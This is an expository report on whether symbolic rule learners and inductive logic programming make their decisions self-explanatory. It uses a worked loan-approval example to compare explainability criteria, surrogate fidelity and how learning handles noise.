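# Do symbolic rule learners explain their own decisions? Criteria, user tests and explanations people can act on

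## What a symbolic rule learner produces

Symbolic rule learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program takes in examples and produces rules written in logic. Given a bank's past loan decisions, such a program could produce a few lines stating who qualifies. A neural network trained on the same records would store what it learned as numbers, from which nobody can read the bank's policy. Rule learning goes back at least to work on learning decision trees in the 1970s. Inductive logic programming (ILP), which learns logical rules from examples and given background knowledge, became a field of its own with a 1991 paper by the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton. Researchers still build on ILP. *XAI-LAW* (2026), for example, presents a tool that uses it to learn and explain legal decisions.

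The main advantage claimed for symbolic rule learners is that people can read their output. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, attribute this readability to the similarity between logic and natural language, and call it crucial for explainable AI. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI*, see research on inductive logic programming (ILP) as a way toward "self-explanatory" systems. From here on, a system counts as self-explanatory if its own model and proofs serve as the explanation, with nothing added afterwards. Whether rule learners meet this definition depends on what they output, which a small invented example can show in full.

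### A loan policy in logic

A lender approves an applicant who has a guarantor with high income, or who has high income and is not in arrears. Arrears means at least two missed payments. Written as a logic program, the policy has three clauses:

```
approve(X) :- guarantor(X,Y), high_income(Y).
approve(X) :- high_income(X), not arrears(X).
arrears(X) :- missed_payments(X,N), N >= 2.
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". `approve`, `guarantor` and the rest are predicates, which name properties or relations that are true or false of things. Capital letters are variables, which stand for anyone or any number, so the first clause reads "X gets approval if some Y is X's guarantor and Y has high income". A fact is a statement about particular things with no conditions, such as `high_income(ana)`. The whole set of rules a learner outputs is called the learned theory.

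Rules and facts together *entail* a statement if it must be true whenever they are. If Dev has high income and no missed payments, substituting Dev for X in the second clause shows that the theory entails `approve(dev)`. Here `not` stands for negation as failure, which treats a statement as false when no proof of it exists. The program searches for a proof that Dev is in arrears, finds none, and treats Dev as not in arrears. New information can therefore remove a conclusion. If we add the fact that Dev has missed two payments, the theory no longer entails `approve(dev)`.

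This report uses two applicants as running examples. Ana has high income, three missed payments and no guarantor. Cal has low income, no missed payments and no guarantor. None of the three clauses has "refuse" as its conclusion. The lender refuses Ana and Cal because neither `approve(ana)` nor `approve(cal)` can be proved from the theory.

### The learning task

In practice the lender has no such theory at the start, only records. Write B for the background knowledge, meaning the facts and rules that the learner receives before it sees any examples. Write E⁺ for the positive examples (here, approvals) and E⁻ for the negative ones (refusals). The ILP task is to find a theory H such that

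- B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺, and
- B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻,

where ⊨ means "entails". Cropper and Dumančić call a theory complete if it meets the first condition and consistent if it meets the second.

Real records contain mistakes, and a learner that must meet both conditions can produce silly rules. Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta (2017) give an example in *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories*. They gave their learner, FOLD, some examples of flying birds plus one flying jet, about which it had no other facts. FOLD learned that birds fly unless they are penguins, and added a rule that X flies if X is on a list containing only the jet. They use such lists to spot noise, which is reasonable, but the lender's equivalent would be a rule that approves X if X is on a list containing only Cal, which anyone could read but which would not explain the approval.

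Most learners therefore relax the task and trade errors against size. Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2025), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*, rank theories by the number of misclassified examples first and by length second, where length counts literals (a literal is a predicate with its arguments, or the negation of one). *HyDI* (2026), which combines ILP with deep learning, uses a single sum instead:

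cost(H) = size(H) + α·FN(H) + β·FP(H)

FN is the number of positive examples that the theory misses, and FP is the number of negative examples that it wrongly covers. The experiments weight the two errors equally or give one three times the weight of the other. For a lender, a higher β increases the penalty on a theory that approves people whom the lender turned down, so the same records could yield a stricter theory. The finished rules do not show applicants how the errors were weighted.

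### From six applicants to three clauses

Here are six past cases. The background knowledge holds everything in the table except the last column.

| Applicant | Income | Missed payments | Guarantor | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | high | 0 | none | approve |
| Eve | high | 1 | none | approve |
| Fay | low | 0 | Gus (high income) | approve |
| Ana | high | 3 | none | refuse |
| Cal | low | 0 | none | refuse |
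| Hal | low | 0 | Ida (low income) | refuse |

One common method starts with a rule that is far too general and specialises it, adding a condition at a time. FOIL, a 1990 system by Ross Quinlan that FOLD extends, picks the condition with the highest information gain:

gain = t · (log₂ [p₁ / (p₁ + n₁)] − log₂ [p₀ / (p₀ + n₀)])

The rule covers p₀ positive and n₀ negative examples before the condition is added, and p₁ and n₁ after. The number of positives it covers both times is t. The gain is high when the condition excludes refusals and keeps approvals.

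The starting rule is `approve(X)` with no conditions, which approves all six people, three of them wrongly. Adding `high_income(X)` leaves Dev, Eve and Ana, for a gain of 2 × (log₂ ⅔ − log₂ ½), or about 0.83. Requiring at most one missed payment leaves everyone except Ana, for a gain of 0.79. Requiring a guarantor leaves Fay and Hal, one approved correctly and one wrongly, for a gain of 0. The learner therefore adds `high_income(X)`, which has the largest gain.

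The rule still approves Ana. The learner could keep adding conditions, or treat Ana as an exception to a rule that is broadly right. FOLD-R++, a later version of FOLD by Wang and Gupta (2021), stops adding conditions and looks for exceptions once the wrongly covered examples fall to a chosen fraction of the rightly covered ones. At a fraction of 0.5, it would stop here, because the rule wrongly covers only Ana and rightly covers Dev and Eve. On a census dataset, Wang and Gupta got hundreds of rules in about ten minutes with the fraction at 0, and 13 rules in about ten seconds with it at 0.5.

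To find the exception, the learner swaps the positive and negative examples. Ana is now the positive example, Dev and Eve are the negatives, and the same search looks for a condition that distinguishes Ana from them. The best is "more than one missed payment", which means at least two. This gives the second and third clauses of the loan theory, except for the name "arrears". FOLD creates a new predicate for the exception (a step called predicate invention) and gives it a placeholder name such as `ab0`, so a person at the lender has to supply the meaningful one.

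A rule now covers Dev and Eve but not Fay, so the learner starts again from the empty rule. This time the best first condition is having a guarantor, but that also covers Hal, whose guarantor has a low income. Adding `high_income(Y)` excludes Hal and completes the first clause.

Other learners work in the opposite direction, from specific to general. They would begin with everything known about Fay, who has missed no payments and has a guarantor with a high income. The learner can drop the condition on missed payments because the clause still covers no refused applicant. If it also drops the guarantor's high income, the clause covers Hal, who was refused, so it restores that condition. The result is the first clause again.

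Popper, the ILP system described in Cropper and Morel's *Learning programs by learning from failures* (2020), works on whole theories and uses both directions at once. Take a theory whose only rule approves anyone with a guarantor. It wrongly approves Hal, so it is too general, and every more general theory will approve him too. It also wrongly rejects Dev, as will every more specific theory. Popper removes both groups from the search without testing them. This pruning is necessary because there are so many possible theories. With eight predicates about lists and numbers, and at most four literals and four variables in a rule, Cropper and colleagues count at least 3,183,545 possible rules, and a theory can be any subset of them.

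### Other theories that fit the same records

The loan theory gets all six applicants right, but other theories do too. None of the six has exactly two missed payments, so a theory that defines arrears as three or more missed payments would also match every recorded decision. It would, however, approve a high earner with two missed payments, whom the first theory would refuse. The learner set the cut-off at two because it places cut-offs just above a value found in the data.

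The same data can also yield rules of a different form. FOLD-R++ scores conditions with a slightly different formula from FOIL's, and under that formula the limit on missed payments scores higher than high income in the first round. The learner would then output "high income and at most one missed payment", with no exception and no mention of arrears. This rule and the three-clause version agree on all six applicants. A learner that looks for the shortest theory, as Popper does, would also choose this rule.

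Two rules can fit the same data even when one is plainly worse. Shakerin and colleagues gave FOIL two flying birds, a cat and a penguin, and it learned that something flies if it is neither a cat nor a penguin. This rule classifies all four animals correctly, but it would also classify a brick as flying. FOLD, given the same data, learned the sensible rule that birds fly unless they are penguins.

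Short theories seem more likely to work on new cases. In *INDUCTION*, Batzoglou (2026) set language models a task of this kind, asking them to find one logical formula that picks out the labelled objects in each of several small worlds. Among the formulas that succeeded, the compact ones worked far better on new worlds than the long ones that went case by case. But length cannot always decide between theories, since "at least two" and "at least three" are equally long. Decision trees have the same problem. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) starts from the observation that one learning problem typically has many trees of roughly equal quality, which may look very different. So a learned theory can show exactly how a system decides and still be one of many that the lender's records would have supported.

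### Rule lists, rule sets and decision trees

Most rule learners in everyday use are simpler than ILP. They work from a table with one row per applicant and one column per property, and their rules can use only those columns. The first clause of the loan theory does not fit that format, because it refers to a second person and that person's income. Somebody would have to prepare a column called "has a guarantor with high income" in advance. An ILP system can build the condition itself from `guarantor` and `high_income`, provided its background knowledge also covers the guarantors.

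With that column in place, the loan theory becomes a rule list, in which the system tries the rules in a fixed order until one applies:

1. If the applicant has a guarantor with high income, approve.
2. Else, if the applicant is in arrears, refuse.
3. Else, if the applicant has high income, approve.
4. Else, refuse.

The list makes the same decisions as the three clauses and is arguably easier to follow. It also contains explicit refusals, which apply to Ana at line 2 and Cal at line 4. However, each line after the first applies only when the earlier lines do not, so it can mislead when read alone. "In arrears, refuse" is false as a general statement about this lender, who will approve someone in arrears with a rich guarantor. Line 3 leaves out arrears because line 2 has already dealt with it.

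The rules in a rule set have no order, so each can stand alone, but two rules can conflict. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) defines a rule set as a collection of condition-and-outcome pairs plus a default for cases that no rule covers. It uses the term negative overlap when two rules with different outcomes can apply to the same case, and the system then needs a policy for choosing between them. If the four lines above were an unordered set, an applicant in arrears with a high-income guarantor would trigger one rule for approval and one for refusal. The three-clause theory avoids this because both of its `approve` clauses have the same outcome, so an applicant who satisfies both just qualifies for a loan in two ways.

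A decision tree tests one condition at a time and sends each applicant down exactly one branch, so no collision can occur. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) points out that a rule list is a special kind of tree in which every test has at least one outcome that leads directly to a decision. Any tree can also be translated into a rule set, with one rule per branch. Translating a rule set into a tree is harder, and *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) notes that a tree of fixed depth cannot express every rule set. Translating a tree into rules can also leave unnecessary conditions in them. Dev's branch becomes "no guarantor with high income, not in arrears, high income: approve", where the first condition is unnecessary because a guarantor with high income is unlikely to have hurt Dev's chances.

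### The claim under test

The claim that "the rules are the explanation" combines five claims, which can fail separately. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) rejects the simple version, arguing that modern reasoning systems "can hardly be called explainable *just by virtue of being symbolic*". This objection is easier to assess when the five claims are considered one at a time.

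1. **The theory is what decides.** The lender's system applies the learned rules and nothing else. Wang and Gupta have a set-up like this, in which a reasoning program runs the rules that FOLD-R++ has learned and produces both the prediction and a justification for it. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), by contrast, ILP learns its rules from the recorded choices of another system. Such rules may describe that system well, but they do not make its decisions.

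2. **Every decision has a proof**, that is, a chain of rules and facts by which the theory reaches it. Fay's is short: Gus is Fay's guarantor, Gus has high income, so the first clause applies. Ana's is less obvious, given that no clause concludes "refuse".

3. **The proof gives the reasons.** Ana's arrears block the second clause. But Ana also lacks a guarantor, and one with high income would have made the arrears irrelevant. Siala and colleagues hold that even readable rule models still need a separate computation to find which facts about a case were enough to fix its outcome.

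4. **Users understand it.** Three clauses are easy going for a logician. An applicant may stumble over `not`, and a census model with hundreds of rules would defeat most people. Zhang and colleagues, for all their hopes for ILP, concede that research on symbolic AI needs to pay more attention to the people who are supposed to use the explanations.

5. **Users can act on it.** Čyras and colleagues make this part of what an explanation is for: the user should be able to do something with it. Ana might want to know whether to pay off what is overdue or to look for a guarantor, and the loan officer might want to know when to overrule the system.

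## The criteria for calling a learned theory an explanation

Researchers have proposed many criteria for what counts as an explanation of a machine's decision. The three-clause loan theory meets some of them as soon as a learner produces it, but it cannot meet others until someone has observed a person using it.

### Three criteria credited to DARPA

Zhang and colleagues begin their review of ILP with three criteria for explainable AI: prediction accuracy, decision understanding and traceability. They attribute them to the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which started a four-year research programme on explainable AI in 2017. IBM's introductory web page *What is explainable AI?* (2023) uses the same three names but defines them rather differently.

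Prediction accuracy normally means the share of cases that a model gets right, but Zhang and colleagues use the term for explaining how a system derives specific conclusions. A theory can do that well and still be wrong most of the time. If the loan theory turned away half of the lender's good customers, it would still show how it reached each refusal. IBM stays closer to the usual meaning and compares a system's output with the results in its training data. This is a weak test for a rule learner, because a theory with one rule for each approved applicant, naming that applicant, would score perfectly. IBM then confuses the two meanings by giving LIME as the most popular technique for prediction accuracy. LIME explains a classifier's individual predictions by observing how its outputs vary with its inputs, which it can do even if the classifier is usually wrong.

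Zhang and colleagues say that decision understanding involves fostering trust in a system's mechanisms and processes. IBM calls it the human factor. It says that many people distrust AI, and that a company should teach its staff how and why the system makes decisions so that they learn to trust it. Both definitions treat more trust as a success, which seems wrong to me as a general rule.

A loan officer has good reason to trust the theory on an applicant like Dev, who has high income and no missed payments. She should doubt it on a high earner with exactly two missed payments, because the six past cases do not show whether two missed payments count as arrears.

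For Zhang and colleagues, traceability means inspecting a system's actions and their causes and effects, so that people can reason about them and step in where needed. IBM treats traceability as a matter of design, which a developer achieves by, for example, limiting the ways a system can make decisions. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) defines it more precisely: a system is traceable if an outside auditor can follow the causal chain of the whole decision process from input to output. The review distinguishes traceability from justifiability, which means being able to explain why an output was good without explaining how the system computed it. The lender could justify refusing Ana by pointing out that people with three missed payments often default. This might be true and persuasive even if the system had never looked at missed payments.

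### What DARPA published

The citation in Zhang and colleagues' review is to a 2019 article, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by David Gunning, who managed the programme, and David Aha, who led its evaluation team. The three criteria do not appear as a set in that article or in the technical description in DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the announcement that invited research teams to apply.

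Parts of the trio do appear in DARPA's documents, but in other roles. The announcement treats predictive accuracy as a measure of how well a system has learned, and has the evaluator measure it separately from how well the explanations work. Gunning's slides of the same title (2016), shown to prospective applicants, include a chart plotting prediction accuracy against explainability. DARPA worried that increasing one would reduce the other, so accuracy could hardly have been one of its criteria for explainability. IBM's page cites DARPA only for a sentence about future warfighters. It is unclear where the trio first appeared, and it is safer not to call it DARPA's standard.

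DARPA's own framework has five measures of whether an explanation works:

- **User satisfaction:** how clear and useful users say the explanation is.
- **Mental model:** whether users understand individual decisions and the model as a whole, know its strengths and weaknesses, and can predict what it will do.
- **Task performance:** whether the explanation improves the user's own decisions.
- **Trust assessment:** whether users trust the system, and go on using it, to an appropriate degree.
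- **Correctability:** whether users can identify and correct errors. The framework marks this one "extra credit".

The announcement says that the list runs roughly from easier to harder, and that correcting mistakes would be beyond most machine learning techniques of the time. Rule learners have an advantage here because people can edit the rules directly. If the lender decides that arrears should start at three missed payments, somebody can change one number in the third clause. This doesn't show that a loan officer would notice that the number was wrong.

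Gunning and Aha reprint the five measures and give a second list, which omits correctability and adds "explanation goodness", a check of the explanation against criteria fixed in advance. They concede that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but say evaluators must judge explanations by how much they help human users. On this view, nobody can tell whether the loan theory is a good explanation just by reading its clauses, however short they are.

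Early AI systems were mostly symbolic and could output a trace of their inference steps, which became the basis for explanation. The 2016 announcement attributes the decline of these systems to their cost and their brittleness in the real world. By 2019, Gunning and Aha had added that the systems "fell short of user needs for comprehension", since a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. A proof from a learned theory is the same kind of trace, so the same objection applies to it. However, Gunning and Aha cite no study for the remark, and their own chart, which they describe as notional, puts decision trees at the most explainable end. Neither the remark nor the chart settles how well people understand rules.

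### Michie's three levels

Long before DARPA's programme, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a standard that included the human learner. His 1988 paper *Machine learning in the next five years* distinguished weak, strong and ultra-strong machine learning. According to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), Michie wanted to judge machine learners on their predictive accuracy and the comprehensibility of what they produce. Because accuracy is easier to measure, the field mostly pursued it, which favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones.

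A learner meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data, so a neural network can meet it. The loan learner probably would too, because one more record of a high earner with exactly two missed payments would show whether the cut-off should be two or three.

The strong criterion also requires the learner to express what it has learned in explicit symbolic form. The three clauses meet this requirement, but so would an enormous decision tree. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) describes a tree with thousands of nodes in hundreds of levels, printed as a poster for the user, and doubts that the user would understand the decision any better. Much of the case for rule learners rests on their meeting the strong criterion, which tests only the form of the output and not whether a reader understands it.

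The ultra-strong criterion brings the reader in. The learner must teach its theory to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied the data alone. This, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) puts it, "turns explanation into an empirical question". To test it, Muggleton and colleagues defined comprehensibility in 2018 in a way that an experimenter can measure. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) gives the definition. For a theory P and a population S,

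C(S, P) is the mean accuracy with which people from S use P to classify new cases drawn at random from P's domain, after studying P briefly and without seeing it again.

A theory's comprehensibility depends on the population, which is part of the definition. The loan theory could score close to 100% among logicians and much lower among applicants who misread `not`. The definition also requires people to apply the theory "without seeing it again", and they might be unable to remember a long theory that they could apply with the text in front of them.

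A theory can fail the ultra-strong criterion because it is too hard to absorb, like the poster-sized tree, or because it is so simple that people work it out from the data and gain nothing by studying it. The lender's policy might be too simple in this sense, since a careful reader could guess most of it from six records. The theory would help most with cases that the records leave open, such as the high earner with two missed payments, whom a reader of the theory would refuse. But if the lender's real cut-off is three missed payments, that reader has learned the wrong policy despite understanding the theory perfectly.

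Later trials of the criterion have had mixed results. In one, reported in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), explanations written by language models did not yet suffice. In the loan example, the criterion suits the loan officer better than Ana, because the officer deals with new applicants every day, while Ana wants to know about one decision and doesn't need to classify other applicants.

### Whole models, single parts and contrasts

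In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton distinguishes two properties that people often conflate when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step from the inputs to the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.

The loan theory meets both criteria, but not every set of rules does. In a model with hundreds of rules, each rule may make sense even though nobody can work through them all. Conversely, suppose the lender's records contained a column called `score_17`, bought from a credit agency that keeps its formula secret. A single rule approving everyone with a `score_17` above 0.4 would be easy to simulate, but nobody would know what it meant. Lipton denied that rules are inherently interpretable, and thought that an unwieldy rule list could be less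 transparent than a compact neural network.

Following a single applicant down one branch of a huge tree may take only a few steps, even though nobody could work through the whole tree. Such a model can be easy to simulate for Ana's case but far too large for an auditor who wants to know the lender's policy. Lipton allowed for both readings of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one on the work needed for a single prediction.

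Tim Miller's objection applies even to small models. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of work in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, Miller argued that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened *rather than something else*. The alternative, which they often leave unspoken, is called the foil (unrelated to the FOIL learner). Gunning's slides also list "Why not something else?" as a separate question from "Why did you do that?"

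Ana's foil could be either of two people. If she is thinking of Dev, who also has high income and got the loan, the useful answer is that Ana has missed three payments and Dev none. If she is thinking of Fay, who earns less and still got the loan, the useful answer is that Fay has a guarantor with high income. Fay's payment record played no part in the approval. The best explanation changes even though the theory and the facts of Ana's case stay the same. A rule learner's output contains the material for both answers but doesn't show which one Ana wants, so the lender would have to ask her, guess, or give both.

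### Requirements that depend on the use

Perhaps the standard should depend on the application. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) classifies explanations along three dimensions so that developers can match the explanations a system offers to those an application needs.

The dimension they call source is where the explanation comes from. An introspective explanation comes from the process that made the decision, while a post-hoc rationalisation comes from another system or from watching the decisions from outside. Users may be unable to tell them apart. Depth is how far back the explanation goes. An attribute explanation lists the facts about the case that mattered or shows how the model used them. A model explanation also covers how the training data and background knowledge produced the model. Scope is whether the explanation justifies particular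 decisions or teaches someone how the system behaves more generally.

The requirements vary a lot between applications. When someone asks a service robot about a surprising action, Sheh and Monteath think a plausible answer that the person will accept may be better than the true one. For accident investigations and legal compliance, they want introspective explanations that go back to the training data. A loan refusal surely belongs with the compliance cases, and giving Ana a comforting but untrue explanation of why the lender refused her would be worse than giving her no explanation.

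The loan theory is least useful for model explanations. If Ana asks why arrears starts at two missed payments, the clauses contain only the number. The reason depends on the past cases and on how the learner sets its cut-offs. Sheh and Monteath say that decision trees and ILP can support every kind of explanation in their scheme, but a lender could give this one only if it had kept the training records.

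They also warn against calling a model usefully explainable just because its path from data to decision can be traced. Any program on a deterministic computer has such a path, since one could print the contents of its memory at every instruction, just as one could print all the weights and activations of a neural network. Nobody could use either printout, so this kind of traceability does not distinguish rule learners from the systems they are supposed to improve on.

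Their other example is a set of rules that is readable but badly suited to the subject. Suppose the lender approved everyone whose income exceeded their debts. On a graph of income against debts, the boundary between approval and refusal is a diagonal line. An ordinary decision tree compares one quantity at a time with a fixed number, so it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase of many small rules, none of which compares income with debts. Sheh and Monteath consider such a tree to be as uninformative to a person as neural network weights, even if it predicts accurately enough. An ILP system could express the policy in one clause if its background knowledge included a predicate for comparing two amounts.

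Zhang and colleagues instead divide the requirements by audience. They endorse a scheme in which developers and AI researchers inspect the model itself, domain experts explore it through conversation or interactive graphics, and lay users receive an explanation of the outcome with several counterfactuals, meaning statements of what would have led to a different result. Ana would then never see the three clauses. This is a considerable concession from supporters of self-explanatory systems, because most people affected by a decision would receive an explanation made from the rules rather than the rules themselves.

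### Ana's refusal under each criterion

The table applies the criteria to Ana and matches them to the five parts of the claim that the rules are the explanation: (1) the theory itself makes the decisions, (2) every decision has a proof, (3) the proof gives the reasons, (4) users understand it, and (5) users can act on it.

| Criterion | Result for Ana's refusal | Part tested |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy, as showing how a conclusion follows | Met: both routes to approval fail, and the clauses show where | 2 |
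| Prediction accuracy, as agreement with the records | Met: the lender refused Ana and so does the theory | None |
| Traceability | Met only if these clauses made the decision | 1 and 2 |
| Decision understanding | Unknown without asking Ana or the loan officer | 4 |
| User satisfaction and mental model | Unknown without a user test | 4 |
| Task performance, trust and correctability | Unknown without a user test | 5 |
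| Michie's strong criterion | Met: the theory is symbolic | None |
| Michie's ultra-strong criterion | Unknown without a user test | 4 |
| Lipton's two kinds of transparency | Met: the theory is short and its predicates have plain meanings | 4, in part |
| Miller's contrast | Not met until the lender knows Ana's foil | 3 |
| Introspective source | Met only if these clauses made the decision | 1 |

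The criteria conflict most clearly when the lender has to write to Ana. The lender could give the whole derivation, explaining that the first clause fails because she has no guarantor, that the second fails because, although she has a high income, her three missed payments count as arrears, and that there are no other routes to approval. It could instead tell her only that she has missed three payments.

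An auditor would prefer the full letter, because the short one omits the search for a guarantor and so breaks the chain from input to output. Ana might well rate the short letter higher for clarity. The short letter is also the better answer by Miller's standard if Ana is comparing herself with Dev. But it could leave her with a false picture of the lender, who does approve people in arrears if they have a guarantor with high income. Ana would probably be wrong if asked to predict the decision for such a person. The short letter could therefore score well on user satisfaction and badly on mental model, two measures from the same DARPA framework.

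Two rows of the table, symbolic form and agreement with the records, do not test any part of the claim. The claim assumes symbolic form, so meeting Michie's strong criterion cannot count as evidence for the rest of it. Agreement with the records is not one of the five parts because a theory can be a complete and faithful account of how a system decides even when the decisions are bad. Ana, for example, could receive a flawless explanation of a refusal that the lender should not have made.

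## Accuracy, and whether the rules are what decides

A set of rules can faithfully show how a lender decides and still be wrong about who repays, which is a problem of accuracy. If the rules predict repayment well but some other system makes the decisions, the question is one of fidelity, which is how often a surrogate (a readable model fitted to imitate an opaque one) gives the same output as the system it imitates.

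Write f for the system that makes the decisions, g for the readable rules, and y for what actually happened, such as whether a borrower repaid. Over n cases,

accuracy(g) = (number of cases where g(x) = y) / n

fidelity(g, f) = (number of cases where g(x) = f(x)) / n

If the lender runs the learned theory itself, g and f are the same, so fidelity is 100% by definition and only accuracy is in doubt. Accuracy is hard to measure in lending because the lender never finds out whether Ana would have repaid. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem, known as reject inference, among the standard difficulties of predicting default.

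### Ninety-five matches out of 100

Suppose the lender switches to boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Nobody can read the resulting model, so the lender keeps the three-clause loan theory as a surrogate to explain its decisions.

The boosted trees refuse 20 of the next 100 applicants. The rules give the same answer as the trees for 95 of the 100, so their fidelity is 95%. The other five applicants have high income, no arrears and no guarantor. The trees refuse them because they have only just started their jobs. The rules contain nothing about jobs, and approve all five.

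These five people will want to know why the lender refused them, but the only explanation available implies that they were approved. Because all five are among the 20 refusals, fidelity is only 75% for refused applicants, the group most likely to ask for an explanation. The overall figure is also less impressive given that a surrogate that approved everybody would score 80%.

The surrogate's explanations may also be wrong for some of the 95 matches. The rules refuse Ana because of her arrears. Perhaps the boosted trees refused her because she had just changed jobs, and would have refused her even with a perfect payment record. The match still raises the fidelity score, which compares only the outputs. The surrogate therefore explains at most 95 decisions correctly, and possibly far fewer.

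High fidelity doesn't guarantee equal accuracy either. When two yes-or-no systems disagree about a case, exactly one of them is right. If the boosted trees are right about 90 of the 100 applicants and the rules disagree with them about five, the rules could be right about as few as 85 or as many as 95, depending on which system is right about those five.

### Rules extracted from opaque models

One way to extract rules is to feed cases to the opaque model, record its answers, and run an ordinary rule learner on them. Another is to look inside the model and use its parts. Researchers in inductive logic programming (ILP) tried versions of both around 2019.

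Shakerin (2019), in *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models*, ran LIME on every training example, kept only the facts LIME rated most important to the classifier's decision, and gave the reduced table to FOLD. On census data about who earns more than $50,000, this produced 6 rules, which were more accurate than the nearly 130 produced by Aleph, an older ILP system.

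*White-box Induction From SVM Models* (Shakerin and Gupta, 2020) describes an algorithm that builds a set of rules from a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier whose boundary between two classes depends on a small number of training examples called support vectors. The algorithm assigns each training example to the support vector that contributes most to its classification, then starts with the support vector that has the most examples. It ranks the facts about that support vector using SHAP, a method that divides a model's output for one case among the facts about that case, and adds them to a rule in that order. For a numeric fact, the rule uses the range from the smallest to the largest value among the assigned examples. If the rule is accurate enough, the algorithm adds it to the set and moves on to the remaining examples.

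On a credit dataset, the rules were 83% accurate, compared with 84% for the SVM and 78% for Aleph, and were 22 lines long, compared with 30 for Aleph's. Shakerin and Gupta describe their rules as having high fidelity, which they measure with the F₁ score, an average of precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of positive cases found). But these scores must measure accuracy against the true answers, because the SVM's own F₁ is below 1 on most of the datasets, and it would always be 1 if the scores measured agreement with the SVM.

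The two accuracies do put limits on fidelity, if both models faced the same cases. The models must disagree at least as often as their accuracies differ, and they cannot disagree more often than their errors combined:

accuracy(f) + accuracy(g) − 1 ≤ fidelity(g, f) ≤ 1 − |accuracy(f) − accuracy(g)|

For the credit data, fidelity could therefore be anywhere between 67% and 99%. On an autism dataset, the SVM was right every time and the rules 94% of the time, so fidelity was also 94%. On a heart disease dataset, the rules were 90% accurate and the SVM 80%, so the two must have disagreed about at least one patient in ten.

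The heart result is a good reason to use the rules but gives little reason to trust them as an explanation of the SVM. A hospital could discard the SVM and run only the six clauses, and the rules would then determine each decision. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) extracts sets of 5 to 30 rules from boosted trees that could be used in the same way. These rules predicted better than several methods that build a compact model directly from the data, including small trees trained to imitate a larger model.

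Replacing an opaque system is harder when it controls behaviour over time. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* studies agents that are neural networks trained by trial and error, and uses ILP to turn their recorded choices into rules. In one experiment, two agents fetch shelves in a simulated warehouse. A typical rule is that an agent moves forward when it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

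The study measures the match with an "activation rate". For an action a,

activation rate(a) = (times the agent did a and the rules also gave a) / (times the agent did a)

In the warehouse, the overall rate rose from about 8% early in training to a peak of almost 30%. Even then, the rules missed more than 70% of the agents' actual moves. The measure is also generous, because it doesn't penalise rules for allowing actions that the agent didn't take. A loan theory that concluded both "approve" and "refuse" for every applicant would score 100% on it.

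The rules matched the agents much better on picking up shelves than on moving around. According to the study, this is because an agent can reach the same position in several ways (three left turns equal one right turn), whereas only one action picks up a shelf. The activation rate helps identify which parts of an agent's behaviour the rules capture, but the rules usually can't correctly explain why an agent turned left at a particular moment.

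### Noise, scale and background knowledge

Learning rules directly from the records and then running them avoids the fidelity problem, but ILP systems have had trouble doing this outside small, clean problems.

Zhang and colleagues compared several systems on four textbook tasks, such as learning what a grandparent is. Each task had 100 positive and 100 negative examples, so guessing would score 50%.

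| System | Approach | Tasks solved | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph | Generalises from one example at a time | 2 of 4 | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Metagol | Fills in templates for clauses | 3 of 4 | 0.02 to 3.5 seconds |
| Popper | Rules out theories after each failure | 4 of 4 | 1 to 4 seconds |
| ∂ILP | Learns by gradient descent, like a neural network | 4 of 4 | 8 to 22 minutes |

Even Popper slowed down sharply as the answer got longer. In a task that involved learning a plan for moving a robot, the longest plan Popper found had five moves and took 16 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also judged that Aleph, Metagol and Popper could not handle mislabelled examples, while ∂ILP could but needed too much memory for large datasets.

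The verdict on noise is out of date. *Symbolic Snapshot Ensembles* (2025) scores a theory by the sum of its errors and its size, each with weight 1, as *HyDI* does. A learner can therefore leave some examples wrong if correcting them would take too many rules.

For the six loan applicants, this score, where lower is better, favours a theory that refuses everyone. That theory has no rules and makes three errors, so it scores 3. A theory with the guarantor clause and a clause for high earners with at most one missed payment makes no errors, but its seven literals give it a score of 7. With ten applicants of each kind instead of one, refusing everyone would score 30 and the two clauses would still score 7.

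However, the score cannot distinguish a rare but genuine rule from a mistake in the records. Suppose only two of the lender's sixty past applicants were like Fay, who qualified through a guarantor. Dropping the guarantor clause would remove three literals and add two errors, so the learner would drop it. A lender that used the resulting theory would start refusing people like Fay, and the theory would accurately explain those refusals.

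Other systems let the user decide which records matter. *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP* (2026) uses a learner that lets the user set a separate penalty for leaving each example unexplained, so a lender could set a high penalty for decisions that a senior officer had checked. Better scoring may not help much with noise. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) compared a more elaborate score with the best existing simpler one. The new score did better when nearly all the examples were of one class, but the two did about equally well on noisy data.

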